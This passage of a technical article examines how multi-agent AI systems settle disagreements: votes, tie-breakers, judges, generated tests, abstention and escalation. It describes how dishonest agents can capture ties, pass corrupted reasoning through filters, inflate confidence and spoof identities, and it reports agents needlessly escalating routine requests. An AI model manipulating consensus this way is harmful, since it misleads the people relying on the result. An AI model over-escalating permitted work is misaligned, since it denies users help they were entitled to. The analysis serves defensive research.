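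A tie was possible because the quorum of five out of ten agents was not a majority, so both sides could reach it. With seven agents and the same quorum, only one side could have.

The fallback was safer in this case. If the explanations had differed too much, the protocol would have moved on to step 4, found no lead and returned nothing.

The dishonest agents hadn't seen the other answers, so they created the tie without planning it. An attacker who could see the votes could create one deliberately. This did not happen in a second run of the 50 claims, when the dishonest agents read the other answers first. Any published tie-breaker carries a similar risk, including those in the prose description of the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network.

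### The repair and its cost

Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw with four lines of code that require a lead of at least one vote on both routes. They also measured how many of the 50 claims the protocol would decide if it required a larger lead.

| Lead required | Claims decided when dishonest agents answer blind | Claims decided when they see the other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 45 | 46 |
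| 1 vote | 44 | 46 |
| 2 votes | 43 | 42 |
| 3 votes | 36 | 32 |

In this sample, requiring a one-vote lead eliminated only the decision that the dishonest agents had captured. But with only 50 cases, finding no captured decisions is still compatible with a true capture rate of up to about 6%.

A lead of one vote also leaves other attacks open. Suppose the vote is five to four, with one agent giving a third answer, and both dishonest agents are among the five. Without them, the winning verdict would have lost three to four. To guarantee that the winner is also the honest agents' most common verdict, the lead has to be larger than *f*. If a verdict leads by three and at most two of its votes come from dishonest agents, it still leads by at least one without them. In the experiment, requiring this larger lead meant giving up nine decisions when the dishonest agents answered without seeing the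 other answers and 14 when they saw them.

The guarantee covers manipulation but not mistakes by honest agents. On 14 of the 50 claims, the honest agents' most common verdict differed from the benchmark's answer, partly because the evidence shown to the agents does not always fully support that answer.

### Why comparing the reasoning doesn't settle more cases

Xu and colleagues prove that a protocol that checks both verdicts and reasoning can't safely decide more cases than one that only counts verdicts, as long as both must guarantee that the winner is the honest agents' most common verdict.

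With ten agents, up to two of them dishonest, agreement in reasoning provides that guarantee only if more than (10 + 2)/2 = 6 agents agree. So at least seven agents must have similar reasoning and the same verdict. That leaves at most three agents for any other verdict, so the winner leads by at least four votes. A certified vote needs a lead of only three, so it would have accepted the same verdict.

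The researchers ran both methods on the 50 claims under these stricter conditions. Both methods decided the same claims, 36 when the dishonest agents couldn't see the other answers and 32 when they could. Because the result has a mathematical proof, this match mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

Comparing the reasoning could still be useful if it kept out agents that give the right verdict for bad reasons. In a smaller test on ten claims, dishonest agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents but exaggerated what the evidence showed or replaced the argument with an unsupported one. The protocol reached a decision on all ten claims, and every decision included corrupted reasoning.

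Making the check stricter made this worse. The protocol accepted 85% of the corrupted explanations at the loosest setting in the comparison and all of them at the strictest. No group of explanations could pass the strictest check, so every case went to the fallback, which accepts every explanation that supports the winning verdict without checking its reasoning.

A better filter could catch more corrupted explanations, but it would not solve this by itself. In a larger test, a simple comparison of the words in each explanation caught 38% to 80% of the corrupted ones, depending on the type of attack, while the original filter caught at most 8%. Both were set to flag 5% of honest explanations by mistake. But if the fallback lets rejected explanations back in, an attacker still benefits whenever the filter fails to find a large enough group.

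### Defenses against manipulation

Xu and colleagues tested larger margins and abstention on ties. The evidence for verified identities and limits on near-duplicate candidates is weaker.

#### Margins and abstention

Requiring a minimum lead makes it harder for attackers to choose the winner but easier for them to block a decision. Suppose the required lead is three and the honest agents split six to two. If two dishonest agents join the minority, the vote becomes six to four and the system returns nothing, even though the attackers couldn't have gotten their own answer accepted. How much that matters depends on how harmful it is for the system to give no answer.

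Setting the required lead also depends on knowing how many agents might be dishonest. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that this number can change while a system is running, because one compromised agent can infect others. For example, a lead of three votes is no longer a guarantee once three agents are dishonest.

#### Verified voter identities

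A margin is useless if one person can add as many voters as they like by creating false identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an investigation that traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

Giving new agents little voting weight helps only up to a point. If each has a hundredth of a normal vote, a thousand of them have the weight of ten normal voters. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a scheme for a shared knowledge base, acknowledges that creating agent identities costs almost nothing. It therefore recommends limiting how quickly people can create them and imposing a registration cost on each operator.

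The system also has to confirm that each vote comes from the agent it is attributed to. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its place in the workflow, so another program that answers in that place can pass as the agent. Retries are especially vulnerable. In 45 recorded runs, agents retried failed tool calls without checking that the same program was answering. Xu and colleagues simulated the signatures and assumed that identities were secure, so their results don't show how well verification works in practice.

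A company that runs all its own agents has less reason to worry about false identities. However, a malicious document that all the agents read could mislead several of them at once, and verifying their identities wouldn't prevent this.

#### Limits on near-duplicate candidates

An attacker with several agents can submit the same answer many times with small changes. One defense is to count very similar candidates only once, but this would also discount agreement among honest agents, which a majority vote depends on. If five agents independently wrote the same correct patch, their five votes would count as one.

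A better limit would count how many independent sources support an answer. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated many reports that all came from one piece of evidence. Methods that treated the reports as independent rapidly lost accuracy as the number of reports grew. The simulation built in this dependence, so it shows why counting sources matters but doesn't test a defense on real agents. Tracing each answer to its source would be hard when all the agents run on the same model.

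#### Confidence scores

Weighting votes by confidence can give attackers another advantage if agents report their own confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for assuming that dishonest agents would report theirs honestly. It proposes instead that the agents receiving an answer judge how much confidence it deserves.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a confidence-weighted vote differed from the honest agents' most common verdict on six of the 50 claims. A plain majority vote never did, but it decided only 45 claims when the dishonest agents answered blind, while the weighted vote decided all 50. Differences in confidence between honest agents may also have caused some of the six results, so the comparison doesn't show how many the attackers caused.

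## When is another response better than a vote?

When patches A and B pass the same tests, the system could count votes, but it could also use any slight preference the judge has, run a new test that might tell the patches apart, ask a developer, or leave the code unchanged.

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Agents that are usually right on unseparated cases | The agents share a mistake |
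| Combine votes with weak scores | Scores with information that the votes lack | The scores repeat the agents' mistakes or favor wrong answers |
| Look for new evidence | A test on which the candidates differ, and a way to tell which result is right | The test is wrong, or both results are acceptable |
| Abstain or escalate to a person | A task that can wait, or a reviewer with time to decide | Reviewers get too many cases or make mistakes |
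| Take a safe default | An action that does little harm whichever candidate is right | The default lasts too long or doesn't suit the situation |

### A cost rule for voting

Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of escalating a case, and *b*, as before, the vote's accuracy on unseparated cases. Suppose for now that escalation always produces the right answer. A vote is wrong with probability 1 − *b*, so it costs (1 − *b*)*L* on average. The system should vote only when

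(1 − *b*)*L* < *c*

In the worked example with five agents, *b* is 50.6%, so voting is cheaper than escalation only if escalation costs more than 49% of what an error costs. Suppose a wrong patch costs $1,000 to find and undo, and a developer's review costs $300. Voting then costs an average of $494 per case, so the system should ask the developer. Someone who used the vote's accuracy on all cases, 78.9%, would put the threshold at 21% and the cost of voting at $211. They would choose to vote and lose an average of $194 on each unseparated case.

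This is a simple form of Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general version, which is to decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. The rule therefore works for any alternative to a vote. If the alternative is to return nothing, *c* is the loss from leaving the bug open.

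Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability *h*, escalation costs *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*, and the condition for voting becomes (*h* − *b*)*L* < *c*. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 49% to 39%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests escalating when the AI system's confidence is below the expected accuracy of a human, which is the same rule with *c* = 0.

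In practice, reviews can be expensive compared with errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that check online content for violations such as hate speech. It estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. At that ratio, accepting a vote that is right only 50.6% of the time costs less than sending the case to a perfect reviewer. Escalation saves money only when the vote is right less than 36% of the time.

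A system doesn't have to treat all unseparated cases alike. In the worked example, the vote's accuracy depends on how the five agents split.

| Split of the five votes | Share of unseparated cases | How often the vote is right | Escalate if a review costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 23% | 75.5% | 24% of an error |
| 4 to 1 | 33% | 44.1% | 56% of an error |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 42.6% | 57% of an error |

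If a review costs 40% as much as an error, the cheapest policy is to accept unanimous answers and send the rest for review. The average cost per case is then 36% of the cost of an error, compared with 40% for reviewing everything and 49% for always voting.

In practice, it may be hard to tell when a vote can be trusted. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions and found that repeated voting made the right answer less likely on most of them. The paper tried three signals for deciding when to trust the vote, and all three failed: agreement between answers, how spread out the model's predictions were, and how strongly it preferred its chosen answer.

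### Adding weak scores to the vote

The easiest change is to use scores the system already has. Weighting votes by a judge's ranking added about seven points in Ji and colleagues' experiment, but other scores have helped much less. In Althoubi's tests, votes weighted by confidence differed from the plain vote on only 1.5% of decisions, and they were right on 56.3% of those. Even if the plain vote had been wrong on all of those decisions, weighting would have gained less than one point.

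The likely reason is that most of Althoubi's scores measured features of the attempts themselves, such as an answer's length or the probability the model gave it. Ji and colleagues' judge read and compared the candidates' explanations, which can reveal an error the model made confidently. Althoubi also trained a program to combine six of the scores, but it brought no gain on types of questions it had not been trained on.

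A program that learns from past debates may do better than a vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks. When they disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A small classifier, which is not a language model, was trained to use features of the debate log to decide when to overturn the majority. Its decisions to overturn were right 81.2% of the time. A language-model judge recovered more correct minority answers, but it overturned so many correct majority answers that overall accuracy fell.

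### Finding a test that separates the candidates

If two programs have passed the same tests, the system can search for an input on which they behave differently. *BACE* (2026), which presents a system for writing code and tests together, does this in four steps:

1. It finds programs that have given identical results on every test so far.
2. It shows a language model two of these programs and the tests that both pass, and asks for a script that generates new inputs.
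3. It runs both programs on those inputs until their outputs differ.
4. It saves the input as two rival tests, one expecting each output.

For example, patches A and B might both split restaurant bills correctly when the total divides evenly. With $10 and three people, A returns shares of $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34, while B returns $3.33 three times. If the bug report requires the shares to add up to the total, A is right.

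If the report allows rounding, both patches may be acceptable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, warns that two valid patches can produce different permissible outputs or handle unspecified inputs differently. A difference between patches gives a reviewer something specific to check, but it doesn't always show that one patch is wrong.

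The system also needs a reliable way to decide which output is correct, and AI-written tests are still weak at this. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 programming tasks and ran them against tests written by coding agents. The tests from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. These tests reproduced the bug and sorted every patch correctly on 9.2% of the tasks, the best result of any agent.

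Such strict tests can still be good at breaking ties. Suppose A is correct, B is not, and the test's results on the two are independent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates:

- The test passes only A with probability 0.502 × 0.886 = 44.5%.
- It passes only B with probability 0.498 × 0.114 = 5.7%.
- In the remaining 49.8% of cases, A and B are still tied.

When the test separates the patches, it picks the correct one 89% of the time. A test that rejects both does no harm if the system, like Agentless, ignores tests that every candidate fails. The tests from Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 76.5% of correct patches and rejected 74.1% of incorrect ones. By the same calculation, they would leave only 37% of pairs tied and pick the correct patch in 90% of the rest. These figures are probably too optimistic for a real fallback, because the candidates that reach it have already got the same results on earlier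 tests.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a test separated patches for poor reasons. The task was to let the Caddy web server accept several network addresses in one setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it passed a patch that fails the official tests. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it failed a patch that passes the official tests. The bug report did not mention the order of the addresses or the error message.

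### Letting evidence overrule the majority

Evidence can also limit when a judge may override a vote. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, make the majority answer the default. On questions that a system answers from documents, an alternative can replace that answer only if the alternative appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't. The rule works as follows:

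- If the majority answer appears in the documents, keep it.
- If it doesn't, but the judge's choice does, return the judge's choice.
- If neither appears, but a separately derived answer does, return that answer.
- If none of the three appears, keep the majority answer.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Qatar, most candidates say Dubai, and the judge prefers Doha. If the documents mention only Doha, the system returns Doha. If they also mention Dubai in another context, the system keeps the majority's wrong answer. The rule can replace a correct answer with a wrong one only if the documents contain the wrong answer and not the correct one.

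Arithmetic questions have no documents to search, so a checker works out its own answer and tests whether it is consistent. That answer replaces the majority's whenever the program can parse it, so the majority vote is again a fallback.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad compared four ways of choosing from the same candidates. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several documents.

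| How the system chose | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge alone | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Majority unless evidence overrules it | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

The last column comes from a test that the researchers ran once, after they had finalized the rule. They also examined each of those 30 decisions and found that the system kept the majority answer on 22 questions, took the judge's choice on four, and took a separately derived answer on four. These eight changes gained two correct answers and lost none.

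The majority was right on only six of the 30 questions, so losing none of those six correct answers is weak evidence of safety. The true loss rate could still be as high as 39%. The two-answer gain over the majority could also easily be due to chance.

The larger tests give better evidence of the harm the rule can do. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad used a significance test that counts only the questions on which two methods differ, and each published value fits just one combination of gains and losses, so the counts can be worked out. The rule corrected six wrong majority answers on HotpotQA without replacing any correct ones, but on GSM8K it corrected 20 and replaced eight correct answers with wrong ones. The absence of losses on HotpotQA therefore doesn't extend to the arithmetic version of the rule, which replaces the majority answer much more freely.

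The candidates came from small models and the judge was small too, which partly explains the low scores. Exact matching also misses correct answers that are worded differently, and finding a name in a document doesn't prove that it answers the question. A similar rule for patches could keep the majority's patch unless it fails a test that another patch passes and the bug report clearly supports that test.

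### Comparing the reasoning where agents disagree

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor to compare agents' arguments from the point where they diverge. It divides each argument into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree that forks wherever the reasoning differs. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with better support.

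In one example, several agents had to work out how much pizza a group needed. One line of reasoning mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted someone named Kate whom the problem didn't mention. Both explanations read well as a whole, but the errors were easier to see when the auditor compared the steps.

AgentAuditor improves on a majority vote only if it fixes more wrong majorities than it spoils correct ones. Suppose that on a share *w* of the questions the majority is wrong but at least one agent is correct, and that the majority is right on the rest. On school mathematics, AgentAuditor fixes 65.4% of the wrong majorities and spoils 2.7% of the correct ones. It therefore helps overall if 0.654*w* > 0.027(1 − *w*), which is true when *w* is above about 4%.

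| Method and type of question | Correct majorities kept | Wrong majorities fixed | Helps if the majority is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor, school mathematics | 97.3% | 65.4% | 4% of cases |
| Ordinary judge, school mathematics | 89.6% | 6.7% | 61% of cases |
| AgentAuditor, competition mathematics | 91.7% | 81.8% | 9% of cases |
| Ordinary judge, competition mathematics | 83.3% | 72.7% | 19% of cases |

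An ordinary judge would therefore make results worse on school mathematics unless the majority was usually wrong. AgentAuditor also processed less text than the judge because it didn't reread every explanation in full. It averaged 973 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge.

Its advantage shrinks as the agents improve. On school mathematics, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points over a majority vote with a small Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a stronger Qwen model. It also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no useful branch point.

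### Which votes are worth checking

Any extra check takes time or money, so a system with a limited budget has to choose which votes to check. Close votes seem the obvious choice. Krishnamaneni calculated when checking them is the right choice, using a mathematical model of nine agents that answer yes or no.

The agents normally make independent errors 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, something such as a false document misleads them all, and each is then wrong much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer. Each column of the table compares ways of choosing which votes to check, using the same number of checks. A vote is close if its margin is three or less, such as six to three.

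| | Misled agents are wrong 80% of the time | Misled agents are wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes checked | 26% | 24% |
| Error rate with no checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Check close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Check votes at random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Check where the expected gain is largest | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When misled agents are wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes is worse than checking votes at random. All nine agents are wrong in 0.9⁹ = 39% of the misleading cases, or 3.9% of all cases. All nine are right in 0.8⁹ = 13% of ordinary cases, or 12.1% of all cases. About 24% of unanimous votes are therefore wrong, so unanimous votes are the ones to check first.

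A check is worth buying if it costs less than (*e* − *v*)*L*, where *e* is the majority's error rate for votes with that margin, *v* is the verifier's error rate, and *L* is the cost of an error. For these unanimous votes, *e* − *v* is about 22 percentage points, so a check is worth up to about 22% of *L*. If the agents were wrong only 80% of the time when misled, 10% of unanimous votes would be wrong, and a check would be worth at most 8% of *L*.

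The verifier also has to be independent of whatever misled the agents. If the same false document always misleads the verifier in the 80% case, checking every vote gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than no checks. Checking only the votes that split five to four lowers it to 10.4%.

These numbers come from a model, not from real agents, and a developer would have to estimate *e* and *v* from cases with known answers. But the model shows why accepting unanimous votes and escalating the rest can fail. That policy worked in the five-agent example because unanimous votes were the most accurate there.

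### Abstaining

If no practical check can settle a case, the system can return no answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) measures how many right answers a system gives up this way. The paper's system, SilentGuard, protects agents without using votes. These agents request data from online services, which sometimes ignore part of a request and return a plausible but wrong number.

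Suppose 150 records in a catalog match condition 1, and 40 of them also match condition 2. An agent requests the records that match both, but the service ignores condition 2 and returns 150. SilentGuard then requests the records that match condition 1 but not condition 2. If the service ignores condition 2 again, it returns 150 again. The two results should total 150 but total 300, so SilentGuard withholds the number.

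Across seven openly available models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers on faults of this kind from 74.0% to 1.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because SilentGuard usually can't recover the true number and reports that the answer is unknown instead.

Faults are less common in normal use, so Dip and colleagues also calculated results for a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks had a fault. Without protection, the agents answered 90% of the tasks, and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, they answered 67%, and 3.3% were wrong. For every 100 tasks:

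| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

SilentGuard avoids about 20 wrong answers but leaves 23 more cases unanswered. That trade is worthwhile unless a missing answer is more than about 87% as bad as a wrong one. It is less attractive for faults that the check wasn't designed to catch. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

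Developers who want a system to abstain when it cannot tell candidates apart should write that rule into the program rather than leave it to an agent's judgment. When SilentGuard's check only warned the open models that a number had failed, they still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, with large differences between models.

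### Escalating to a person

A strict majority vote sometimes has no winner, which is a natural point to escalate. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested how often this happens. The benchmark has 2,400 workplace requests, based on sources such as accident reports, and the right response to each is to cooperate, refuse or escalate. Three agents each recommended a response, one looking for policy violations, one for hidden harm, and one for a need for oversight.

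The vote had no usable majority when all three disagreed or when the program couldn't read their answers. This left between two and 491 requests unresolved, depending on the model, or 6% on average. Sheshanarayana and Magar excluded these requests when they calculated the vote's accuracy. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which had 491, the vote was right on 49.3% of the requests it settled but on only 39.2% of all 2,400. If a company sent every unresolved request to a person, it would send about 250 times as many for Qwen-2.5-7B as for the model with two.

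Letting a model combine the recommendations created a different problem, unnecessary escalation. On average, a single agent escalated 3.8% of the requests that it should have handled directly, while three specialists and a model making the final decision escalated 28.3%. In one case, an analyst asked a librarian to find government reports on transport security. Two specialists recommended helping, but the deciding model followed the third and escalated the routine request. The specialists all looked for risks, which probably made escalation more likely than it would be with other roles.

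Choosing carefully which cases to escalate can save reviewers a lot of work. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways to choose which of 136 patients' AI-assigned treatment histories clinicians should review. Reducing the remaining error to 5% took 112 reviews on average when cases were chosen at random, 84 when they were chosen by the model's own confidence, and 63 when they were chosen by a score based on evidence.

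*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority for reviewing an error should depend not only on how likely the error is, but also on how much harm it would do, what the review costs, and whether a reviewer could fix the problem. For instance, if a bug report doesn't say what the program should do, a developer may be unable to choose between two patches. It would then be better to ask whoever reported the bug.

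Showing a developer the vote split and an input on which the patches differ may be more useful than showing the winning agent's argument. The paper on prediction markets cites a study in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

### Taking a safe default

A system can use a safe default instead of choosing between the candidates. A repair system could leave the code as it is, and the agents planning a database move could keep the data on the old servers. Developers choose the default in advance because it does little harm, so they don't need to know which candidate is right. In the cost rule, *c* becomes the expected cost of the default.

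An action that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. During the San Francisco power cut, people posted videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Later that day, Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park out of the way, then brought them back to their depots in groups.

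The right default also depends on the mix of cases. At SF Express, approving undecided appeals worked well because most appeals deserved approval.

Defaults can also become more expensive over time. Suppose the bug in the $1,000 example costs $50 for each day it stays open. Leaving it for a day and then paying $300 for a developer's review costs $350, less than the average cost of $494 for voting immediately. If no developer is free for four days, the delay and review together cost $500, and voting becomes slightly cheaper.
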